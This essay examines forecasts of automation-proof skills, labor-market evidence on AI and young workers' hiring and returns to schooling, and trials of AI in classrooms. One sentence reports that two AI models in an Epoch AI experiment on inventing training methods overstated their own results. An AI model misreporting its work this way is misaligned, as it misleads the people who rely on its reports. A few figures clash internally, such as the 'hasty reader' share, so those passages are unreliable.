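Deming wrote that social interaction had proved difficult to automate "at least so far". His model also suggests that AI could reduce the value of social skills even if it has none. Ana and Ben gain from working together because each is slow at something. If an AI system makes Ana's charts in a few minutes, she has less reason to bring in Ben, and being easy to work with earns her less. But if AI takes over most solitary work and leaves people with meetings and clients, social skills could become more valuable.

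### The lists against AI in late 2026

Economists in 2003 thought reading handwriting and driving in cities were too hard for computers, but banks were already using neural networks to read the amounts on some checks. City driving took longer. Waymo, Google's sister company, began selling driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 16 years after Levy and Murnane used a truck driver's left turn as their example of something computers could not do.

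Expert thinking has fared worst relative to how much the lists relied on it. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for any computer. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that one of its models had found the core of it with no human input. A proof checker follows rules, like the computers Autor and colleagues described in 2003, but finding the proof was work that Levy and Murnane had reserved for people.

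Levy and Murnane also gave "good judgment in the face of uncertainty" as a reason professional jobs were growing. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. However, Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie. The professionals' lead had fallen from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26.

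AI is still weak at some kinds of original work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One got 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and both overstated their results. A person who could tell that the write-ups were wrong would have been useful, but that is a much narrower claim for expert thinking than the one schools heard in 2004.

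Creativity is no longer safe from machines either, if it means producing new images, songs and stories that people will use. By one count, political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Nieman Lab, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, November 2026). People may still prefer a novel or a painting because a person made it.

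"Communication" is too broad a category. Levy and Murnane's examples included a biology teacher explaining how cells divide and an engineer explaining why a new DVD player is better than the old one. AI can do both. Another of their examples was a manager motivating her staff, which depends partly on her authority over them and on her being there tomorrow. Advice to schools to teach "communication" doesn't separate this kind of work from the explaining that machines now do at low cost.

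Social intelligence is the hardest item to judge. Richard Murnane returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*, a review of *What Should My Children Do?* by the economist Daniel Susskind, who argues that there are no "future-proof skills". Murnane (2026) accepts that AI can imitate empathy convincingly and agrees that parents should not steer children toward particular careers. He still defends soft skills, by which he means communicating well and working in teams, and cites research by Ben Weidmann and David Deming as showing that they have remained useful as AI has developed. But that paper dates from 2020, before people had AI systems they could talk to, so it cannot settle whether these skills are still useful.

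Susskind thinks care work, teaching, nursing and the arts could gain because people value having a human involved, which AI can never supply. This may well be right, but it is a claim about what customers want and does not depend on nurses being better at empathy than machines. It gives schools a reason to train more nurses, if wages rise too, but little reason to add empathy lessons for everyone.

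Manual work in unpredictable places has held up best. Frey predicted that house cleaners would keep their jobs for some time because they handle so many different objects. In Long Finance's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne predicted that robots would reach warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes. In 2013 Levy and Murnane added personal care and food preparation to the tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers. Murnane reports that AI has reduced demand for workers in customer service, data entry and bookkeeping and increased it in construction, heating and cooling, engineering and data science. Some of the demand for construction workers may come from building AI data centers and may not last.

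The reformers who wrote these lists mostly did not recommend jobs like cleaning and food service. Levy and Murnane expected displaced clerks to have to compete for these low-paid jobs, and Frey wanted low-skill workers to learn creative and social skills. Someone who followed that advice in 2013 and left cleaning to write advertising copy would have moved into a job more exposed to automation.

### Can schools teach thinking by itself?

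A correct list would be of limited use if schools could not teach the skills on it. The cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham doubts that they can teach critical thinking as a general skill. In a passage on the education writer Joanne Jacobs's blog, he says that critical thinking may not exist in a general form and that there is "no proven way to teach" general thinking skills "directly". A person who reasons well about car engines, for example, is drawing on years of experience with them.

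Levy and Murnane came close to conceding that expert thinking is largely a specific skill. They closed their paper with comments from a reader, John Alic, who pointed out that expert problem solving depends on having seen many similar problems, and that a very good mechanic may find this experience little help in becoming a plumber. If so, expert thinking takes years to acquire and can lose its value when the job market shifts, the problem that teaching it was supposed to prevent.

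"Transfer" is psychologists' term for using something learned in one setting to solve a problem in another. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. About one in ten students found this solution without help. Others first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and sending it along several roads. About three in ten of them solved the problem, and roughly three-quarters did once the experimenters told them the story might help.

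The students could use the idea, but most didn't notice that it applied, although they had read the story minutes earlier. Levy and Murnane wanted schools to teach this skill of noticing which idea applies. The children who learned to program in Logo in the 1980s also became no better at planning away from the computer.

There is also evidence that schools can teach critical thinking. In 2008 the education researcher Philip Abrami and colleagues combined 117 studies of attempts to teach it. On average, students gained about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The gains were largest when teachers explicitly taught the principles of good reasoning alongside a subject, and close to zero when they taught only the subject and hoped students would pick up the reasoning. Most of these studies tested reasoning during or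 soon after the course, so they are weak evidence of how people think at work years later.

That fits Levy and Murnane's advice to teach expert thinking through history or mathematics, though this is harder than it sounds. Jacobs also cites a European review of curriculum policy, which warned that asking teachers to cover 21st-century skills in every subject often left them confused and overworked.

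Rick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has made the strongest case for leaving the curriculum alone. In *AI Changes NOTHING About What Students Need to Learn* (January 2026), he accepts that AI is changing the economy but rejects the idea that schools should therefore do less academic work and more "communication, problem-solving, and collaboration", arguing that students "can't think deeply about nothing".

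In November 2026 he put the question to one of the movement's early supporters in an interview for Education Week, *21st-Century Skills Were All the Rage. Are They Still Relevant?* The supporter argued that the concept of "knowledge" needs to be modernized. Debating how to modernize it is more useful than debating skills against knowledge, because a school can act on it. For example, a school can ask whether students need to know more statistics and less trigonometry, without treating either as a substitute for knowledge.

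Hess goes too far in saying that nothing should change, since schools can reasonably consider what machines do when deciding what to leave out of a subject and how to test it. But his position is the safer one. If reasoning turns out not to transfer, students who learned it through history will still know some history, while students who took a separate course in critical thinking will have gained little. Knowledge also helps people check machines. If an AI system gave the right date for the Armada but the wrong reason why it mattered, a student who had only memorized 1588 would accept the answer, while one who had worked out the date from the settlement of Virginia might not.

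## AI at work since 2022: which skills gain and which lose

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been able to compare the forecasts of which skills would be safe with actual hiring and pay. Most American workers in jobs that AI can do have kept those jobs. But young people have found fewer openings in them, and there are signs that a year of schooling adds slightly less to pay in these jobs than it used to. How much of this AI has caused is still in dispute.

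### Fewer openings for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks monthly employment using records from ADP, a payroll company serving firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. An August 2026 update extends the data through June. The study follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 onward. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up.

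The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 35 to 49 did well even in exposed jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

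The study's headline figure of 19 percent comes from comparing those two changes. If each set of occupations had started with 1,000 young workers, the less exposed set would now have 1,100 and the more exposed set 890, which is 19 percent fewer than if the more exposed set had kept pace. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The shortfall was 15 percent by the same measure in July 2025.

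Young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both more and less exposed occupations. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed, so the gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also describes firms adjusting through hiring rather than dismissals. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, though ADP's figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

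Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the result, so the decline extends well beyond the weak market for computer science graduates. The most exposed group also includes bank tellers, receptionists, bookkeepers and office clerks, the kind of work that high schools opened to young women a century ago. Women hold more exposed jobs than men at every age, and employment has fallen more steeply among young women than among young men.

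### Automating a task or helping with it

Whether AI substitutes for workers or complements them should depend on how people use it. Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, publishes data on the tasks people bring to Claude, which distinguish between handing a task over and working through it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these data to the payroll records. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation above average on handing tasks over, which is roughly the difference between a typical occupation and one in the top sixth. The effect shrank steadily with age and was close to zero past 50. In occupations where people mostly worked through tasks with Claude, young workers' employment held up, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

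This is the study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office hiring would track how people use a chatbot. But the usage data date from 2025 and 2026, after the decline had begun, so some offices may have handed junior tasks to Claude because they had already stopped hiring juniors.

The researchers also scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. They counted an occupation as codified if it required a lot of formal education and drew on subjects such as mathematics and law, and as tacit if it required work experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching others. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in the more codified occupations, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in the more tacit ones. When the researchers account for how many of an occupation's workers went to college, the result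 for experienced workers holds, but the result for beginners is no longer statistically significant. The slower growth for beginners in codified occupations could therefore reflect anything that has recently hurt graduates' job prospects.

### How much of the gap is AI?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision. The biggest complication is education. Young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference was 9 points, and in a second sample it was 6, too small to distinguish from zero.

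The better figure depends on why graduates' jobs have done badly. If AI replaces what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes a rival explanation. We can't tell which from the data, because graduates hold no more than 35 percent of the jobs in any of the least exposed occupations. But the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, which suggests that poorly prepared graduates are not the whole explanation.

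The timing also makes it harder to blame AI for the deterioration in occupations exposed to it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms that had overhired during the pandemic were already cutting back. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reviewed the evidence, found it inconclusive, and cited two papers that date the deterioration to before ChatGPT.

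Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during the pandemic, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 came afterward, and the decline continued after interest rates had peaked and started to come down, which is hard to explain as an after-effect of the pandemic. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from a Stanford policy institute, reports that the decline becomes notable only in 2024 once the researchers control for other shocks. AI is a more plausible cause at that date, since the models of 2022 could do little office work unaided.

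Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, which makes them less worth hiring, and the jobs people can do from home are mostly the ones AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and found that remote work did not explain it. They suggest that the results differ because the studies used different data. The studies also defined junior hiring differently, one by the worker's age and the other by the seniority of the role.

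ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and those 2 points are within its margin of error. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree about schools, hospitals and public administration, where the survey shows young people gaining in exposed jobs. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of this. The evidence is therefore strongest for business offices, so a student aiming for a bank has more reason to worry than one aiming for a hospital.

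AI has had little visible effect on unemployment among workers as a whole. SIEPR reports that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI from 2022 to 2026, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Recent graduates have fared worse, with unemployment of 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Firms that bought AI tools expanded their workforces by 10 percent over the next two years, though growing firms may be more likely to buy new software.

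### What a year of school is worth now

Payroll counts don't show whether employed people still earn as much for their education. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tried to find out. In their model, a worker's output depends on codified knowledge and judgment, and AI supplies the same codified knowledge to everyone, whether or not they learned it at school.

Suppose output is the square root of codified knowledge times judgment, and two workers have equal judgment. One has 10 units of codified knowledge, and the other, who stayed in school longer, has 12 and produces about 10 percent more. If AI gives each another 10 units, they have 20 and 22, and the second worker's lead falls to about 5 percent. Both produce more than before, so AI can make educated people more productive while making their education worth less.

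Judgment works differently in the model. Consider a lawyer who can research three cases a week and has the judgment to argue five. Better judgment would not help this lawyer, since research is the bottleneck. If AI raises the research to eight cases, judgment becomes the bottleneck, and another year of practice lets the lawyer argue more cases. People learn fastest at the start of a career, so the gain should be largest then. Some of what veterans know is routines for working without AI, and those lose value.

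Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested this on about 656,000 pay records, from 2018 to June 2026, in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, including lawyers, software developers and financial managers, with the least exposed quarter, including truck drivers, waiters and construction laborers. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the return to schooling rather than in pay itself, so a general rise or fall in lawyers' wages would not affect the result.

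Before ChatGPT, each year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay among people in the same AI-exposed occupation, and with 1.7 more in the comparison jobs. Afterward, the return in exposed jobs fell by about 0.55 log points, while the comparison figure stayed at 1.7. At the new rate, four years of study add 27.8 log points in exposed jobs, down from 30. Someone who would earn $20 an hour in an exposed job without those four years would earn about $26.40 with them, down from about $27.00. The margin of error for the loss runs from roughly a third of this estimate to two-thirds above it.

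This is a small loss, and college still pays well if these figures are right. The estimate also depends on how the researchers treat the best-paid people. The survey conceals exact earnings above a cap, which affects 11.5 percent of workers in the exposed jobs and less than 1 percent in the others. In 2023 the Census Bureau changed how it chooses substitute values for the concealed earnings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate those earnings statistically instead. When they used the bureau's values, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.09.

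Levy Yeyati and colleagues have a good answer to this. The bureau assigns the same pay to everyone above the cap in a given month, which erases any difference that schooling makes among them. When they imposed one cap on all the years, the fall was 0.53 log points. But the economist Absawy used the same survey in 2026 and reported that the premium for education had risen. Levy Yeyati and colleagues attribute that rise partly to the earnings hidden by the cap. They also found a fall of similar size between two groups of jobs that both had little exposure to AI, where returns had been converging since before ChatGPT, so a fall of half a log point can evidently happen without AI. The finding fits the model and passes several other checks, but it is not yet firm enough to use in advising an 18-year-old.

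### Who is missing from the early-career figures

In exposed jobs, the return to experience rose early in a career and fell late in one. Another year of experience became worth 0.26 log points more for someone three years out of school and 0.12 points less for someone 25 years out, with no clear change at 15 years. These changes are small too. The early gain adds up to about 1 percent of pay between a worker's first and fifth years.

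Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that reduced hiring could have produced some of the early gain. If firms hire fewer beginners, those they hire may differ from earlier recruits, which would change the pay of people with one, three and five years of experience even if experience had not become more valuable.

The direction of the distortion depends on which beginners are missing. Suppose half of all beginners earn $20 an hour and half earn $30, so that they average $25, which is $8 less than people with five years' experience. If firms stop hiring the weaker half, the average beginner earns $30, the gap narrows to $3, and experience appears to pay less. If the best-paying firms stop hiring beginners, the average beginner earns $20, the gap widens to $13, and experience appears to pay more. Only the second case matches what the researchers found. The same result could also appear if firms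 filled vacancies with only the strongest people who already had three or four years' experience elsewhere.

The available evidence suggests that these distortions are modest. If well-paid beginners' jobs had disappeared first, starting pay for young recruits should have varied with AI exposure, but there was no obvious relation in the payroll data. In the household survey, the share of workers under 30 in exposed jobs fell by only 1.4 percentage points relative to the comparison jobs, and the decline began before ChatGPT.

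A more serious doubt is that some of the results depend on how exposure to AI is measured. With the ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, the return to schooling still falls by 0.42 log points, but the early-career gain is much weaker. The late-career loss is also uncertain, because late-career pay may already have been drifting before 2022. There is therefore less support for the popular advice that AI makes experience more valuable than for the claim that it makes schooling slightly less valuable.

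### Evidence from other countries

Denmark has the best data on people who use AI at work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Workers had taken up chatbots widely and their tasks had changed, but their earnings and hours had not, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. This is consistent with the American studies, because an average over all workers can hide a loss among beginners, and a rise in the price of one skill can offset a fall in the price of another. But it does rule out the large early effects that many people expected.

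Canada's employment figures look like an ordinary slowdown. Mehdi and Frenette, in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. According to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, growth was weaker among people under 30, but also among people without a bachelor's degree, who are usually less exposed. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, a newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was why firms were hiring fewer young people.

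*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), a French Treasury paper, concluded that nobody could yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because few firms had adopted AI in earnest. It reported that the first layoffs attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, the most exposed industries. Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms in the euro area that used AI more intensively expected to hire more.

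French employers are less hopeful about jobs. In an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 firms, reported by Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI. They expected it to raise productivity more and reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

There is very little evidence from outside rich countries. In *Augmented Human Capital*, Espinal Maya (2026) studied 105,517 Colombian workers and found that jobs with many tasks AI can assist paid better where AI adoption was higher, especially for people aged 46 to 65, but only in formal employment. Espinal Maya estimated AI adoption indirectly, from workers' education, pay, formal employment and the share working for large firms. Places that score high on these measures would probably show a pay premium even without AI.

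### Novices, experts and what AI adds to each

In early experiments, AI helped beginners and weaker workers most. In the best known, published in 2023, a large call center gave its customer service agents an AI system that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Novices and weaker agents improved by 30 percent, while the best agents got no faster and gave slightly worse answers. Programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, finished a set task 56 percent faster, and the less experienced ones gained most. ChatGPT improved the work of weak writers more than that of strong ones.

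The call center system had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, and it gave novices some of the know-how they would otherwise have picked up over months on the job. This supports Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's assumption that AI can supply practical knowledge too. If so, a tacit skill is safe from AI only until somebody records enough examples of people using it.

Novices did worse when they had to judge the AI's advice themselves. SIEPR describes an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The less skilled ended up with lower revenue and profit than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they acted on generic suggestions that did not suit their businesses, while stronger entrepreneurs picked out the advice that did. Bad advice can also do more harm in a small business than in a call center, since a shopkeeper who cuts prices because of it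 can lose a month's income rather than one customer's goodwill.

These experiments tested models far weaker than today's, and even studies from 2025 are already dated. That year METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. METR started a new round with newer tools later in 2025, but in February 2026 it judged the results unreliable because many programmers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thought AI was probably making programmers faster by then.

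Another experiment from 2025, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, bears on Deming's account of why social skills raise wages. Professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on new product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and people who lacked experience in product development gained a great deal from using it. AI supplied much of what a second person had contributed.

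Firms are hiring fewer novices, and this could happen even if AI helps novices most. The experiments measure how much a novice produces once employed, and a firm with a limited amount of work may respond to higher output by employing fewer. Suppose a call center has 50 experts who each resolve three problems an hour and 50 novices who each resolve two, for a total of 250. With AI, the novices resolve 2.6 each and the total rises to 280. If customers still bring only 250 problems an hour, the center needs only 38 or 39 novices. It can reach that number without dismissing anyone, by not replacing novices who leave. Customer service is one of the occupations in which young people's employment has fallen since 2022.

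The novices in that experiment also still answered the customers themselves. A system that can handle the whole conversation does the novice's job instead of helping the novice do it.

### Learning the job without the job

Much of an experienced worker's value comes from years of doing simpler versions of the same work. A junior auditor who has checked a thousand invoices, for example, notices an unusual one. Employers have paid for this learning because beginners did useful work while they learned, and AI can now do much of that work.

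The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, study when the exchange of training for junior workers' routine work breaks down. Suppose a junior analyst costs a firm $80,000 in the first year, in salary and senior colleagues' teaching time, and does $75,000 worth of routine analysis. The firm pays a net $5,000 and gets a trained analyst. If AI can do the same analysis for $5,000, the net cost rises to $75,000. The analyst may then leave for a competitor, so each firm would rather hire people trained elsewhere. In models by Enrique Ide and Z. Cai, such automation raises output now but leaves the next generation less skilled. There is little evidence on whether this is happening, since anyone who has missed out on a first job since 2022 would still be early in their career.

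Graduates could lose more than the fall in the return to schooling suggests. Deming followed Americans up to the age of 60 and found that college graduates earned 27 percent more than other workers at age 25 and 60 percent more at 55. The gap grew mainly because graduates moved into professional jobs where pay rises quickly with time on the job. Much of a degree's value is therefore access to work where people keep learning. Pay records for people who already have such jobs would not show the earnings lost by a graduate who never gets one.

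Schools are badly placed to fill the gap, since they mostly teach the codified knowledge that AI now supplies cheaply. They can offer more practice, for example by having accounting students audit the books of a local charity under supervision. But a student who practices for a few hours a week sees far fewer cases than a full-time worker, and nobody has shown that this kind of practice can replace full-time work.

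Norway's subsidized apprenticeships and the American Career Academies depended on employers willing to take on teenagers. An apprentice electrician could do work that no machine could. An accounting firm that can automate most of a trainee's work would want a larger subsidy to take on a trainee, who would still need enough real work to learn from.

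## AI in the classroom since 2022: what students learn

Students learn a subject by doing exercises, much as junior staff learn a job by doing its routine work. AI can now do most of the exercises that schools set, from a page of algebra to an essay on the Spanish Armada. A student who has AI do them gets a finished assignment without the practice. Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading. It is often harmless, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorizing it, but teachers set essays because students learn by writing them.

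### What students told the OECD

The largest survey of how students use AI comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run every few years by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies and asked about chatbots for the first time. The OECD published the results in September 2026.

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that 86 percent of students across OECD countries had used a chatbot for at least one of four purposes: summarizing a text, starting research on a new topic, drafting written assignments, or simply "to help me learn". About one in five students did so almost every day, while 14 percent said they never or almost never used chatbots for any of the four.

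Students who used chatbots for specific tasks scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not. Andreas Schleicher (2026), the OECD's education director, notes in *PISA 2025* that this is roughly what a 15-year-old learns in a year. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never used AI for drafting averaged 509, while those who used it for drafting every day or almost every day averaged 481.

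Students who used chatbots for summarizing and research between once a month and twice a week did better than those who used them rarely or daily, but on average worse than those who never used them. When students used chatbots to help them learn, weekly users scored about the same as non-users of similar family background, and daily users scored lower.

None of this proves that chatbots lowered anyone's score, just as the higher pay of computer users did not prove that computer skills raised pay. PISA tests each student once, so it cannot compare students' scores before and after they started using AI. Students who avoid chatbots tend to be poorer, so poverty does not explain the gap. But weaker students may well rely on chatbots more, as Schleicher acknowledges. In Thailand and Macao, students who drafted with AI at least weekly scored more than 20 points higher than their classmates, probably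 because of which students use AI there.

The OECD also found that frequent users whose teachers had asked them to judge the quality of AI output scored slightly higher than non-users. This is weak evidence for teaching AI literacy, because wealthier students get more of these lessons. Once the OECD adjusts for family background, students who received the lessons do no better on average than those who did not.

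Chatbots cannot have started the long fall in test scores. Average scores in OECD countries peaked in 2009 for science and 2012 for reading, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Science scores held steady between 2022 and 2025, even though science is the subject in which chatbot users did worse.

Reading scores fit the suspicion better, since about half of their 28-point fall between 2015 and 2025 came after 2022. Advantaged students, who use chatbots more, lost 20 points between 2022 and 2025, while disadvantaged students lost 4. But the OECD lists many other possible causes, including less reading for pleasure, more absence from school and more disruption in class, and its data cannot separate their effects.

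The share of "hasty readers", who answer simple reading questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7 percent in 2018 to 11 percent in 2025. The summary of the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that the share nearly doubled to 9 percent, presumably using a slightly different definition. Students who rush may be more tempted to have a chatbot finish their work, or chatbots may have got them used to rushing, but the survey data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

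### Practicing with AI, then taking the exam without it

Randomized trials can separate the effect of AI from differences between students who choose to use it and those who don't. In the best-known trial, Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 high school students in Turkey practice mathematics in one of three ways and then take an exam without help. One group practiced with their usual materials. Another could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4 for anything, including the answer. A third used a chatbot built on the same model but instructed to give hints designed by teachers and to withhold the solution.

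According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with the unrestricted chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students who practiced without AI, but 17 percent worse on the exam. Students with the hint-giving tutor also did better in practice. On the exam, they scored 0.18 standard deviations above those with the unrestricted chatbot, as Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, but no better than students who had practiced without AI. The hints only prevented the harm from the unrestricted chatbot, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out.

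Both AI groups did much better in practice, but neither learned more. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have concluded that the unrestricted chatbot was helping. Homework used to give teachers a rough idea of what students could do, but in this trial practice scores were misleading even when the AI gave only hints.

Time spent on the work seems to be part of the explanation. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the exam losses, while those who took as long as everyone else scored the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that students on a commercial learning platform spent less time on math problems after ChatGPT's release and learned less from them. The platform's data cover millions of answers over nearly three years. But students were not randomly assigned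 to use AI, so the result depends on comparing problems that are easier to hand to AI with those that are harder, and supervised work with unsupervised.

### Trials in which students learned more

Other trials have found gains, some of them large. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which instructors built their own AI tools for 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Some made tutors that set practice problems, and others had students interview simulated managers. The 7,200 students took exams without AI, mostly on paper. A lottery decided whether each class got its tools immediately or a term later, and the researchers compared each class's exam results with those from earlier years.

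Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers counted each class equally and by 0.32 when they counted each student equally. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to between the 60th and 63rd percentile. The margin of error is wide, running from 0.06 to 0.59 for the second figure. Students were no more engaged or satisfied with their courses.

Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes for the gain. Most of the tools also required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer, but the trial was too small to show which tools worked. Some of the gain may have come from instructors rethinking their courses, with technical help, rather than from AI. Students in the other classes could presumably use public chatbots, so the trial does not compare learning with AI to learning without it.

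*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured what AI can teach in an hour. The researchers, who work for the company Handshake AI, recruited 2,383 people, mostly students, to take practice sections of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. After a first test, each person spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. People with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about as well. The two kinds of tutoring were statistically equivalent on mathematics, but the researchers could not establish equivalence on verbal questions. The cheapest AI model cost about 7 cents a session, while a human tutor typically charges $75 an hour.

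These students had nothing to hand in, so they had no reason to have the AI do the work for them. The trial is good evidence of how well AI can teach someone who wants to learn. We can't know how much the students remembered a month later, because the second test came straight after the tutoring.

Smaller trials mostly found effects in the same direction. Undergraduate physics students had larger immediate learning gains from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active classroom lessons. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 trials, excluding their own, and found an average gain of 0.19, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29.

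Their own trial is unusual because students could use ordinary ChatGPT however they liked. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 0.28 standard deviations higher right afterward and 0.21 higher a week later. The later result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cheating may have inflated the earlier result, since more students in the AI group broke the rules on that test. Excluding students who admitted cheating cuts that gain to 0.15.

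The setup also removed one of the main temptations of AI, which is to finish early. Most students used nearly all of their 35 minutes, and those with AI spent a little less time writing and more time reading. At home, some would probably have stopped after ten minutes. Students also tend to overrate AI's benefits until they try it. Those who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, while those allowed to use it guessed 3 points, close to the actual gain of 3.9.

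### Hints and answers

Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. A tool that gives answers shows that x is 5, and the student writes it down. A tool that gives hints prompts the student to think about what to do to both sides to get rid of the 5. The student still has to decide to subtract, do it, and see that dividing by 3 comes next, and will have to make those decisions alone on the exam.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI but steered some learners away from letting it do the work. In four of them, the steered group did better on a later test, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. These four included the Turkish trial and one in which students had to take notes while using the AI. In the other two, a tutor that guided students step by step taught no more than ordinary ChatGPT, and written advice on good use led students to paste in fewer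 questions but did not raise their exam scores. In an economics trial that was not among the six, students with unrestricted AI did better than those with a restricted version.

Learners can also use an unrestricted chatbot as a tutor. In one study, people who asked an AI for hints scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on later problems than those who asked for answers. But people who ask for hints may already be more motivated to learn, so comparisons based on learners' own choices are weaker evidence than the experiments.

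The Middlebury researchers read their students' chat logs and found that 61 percent of those who used the AI worked with it, mostly asking it to explain things, while 9 percent had it do the work. The rest mostly did both. The 9 percent, only about six people, handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing on their own, they did slightly worse than students who had never had AI.

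A tool that gives hints protects students only if they have no other tool to use. The Turkish students practiced in class, but a student at home who finds the hints annoying can ask another chatbot for the answer.

### Why beginners hand over the most

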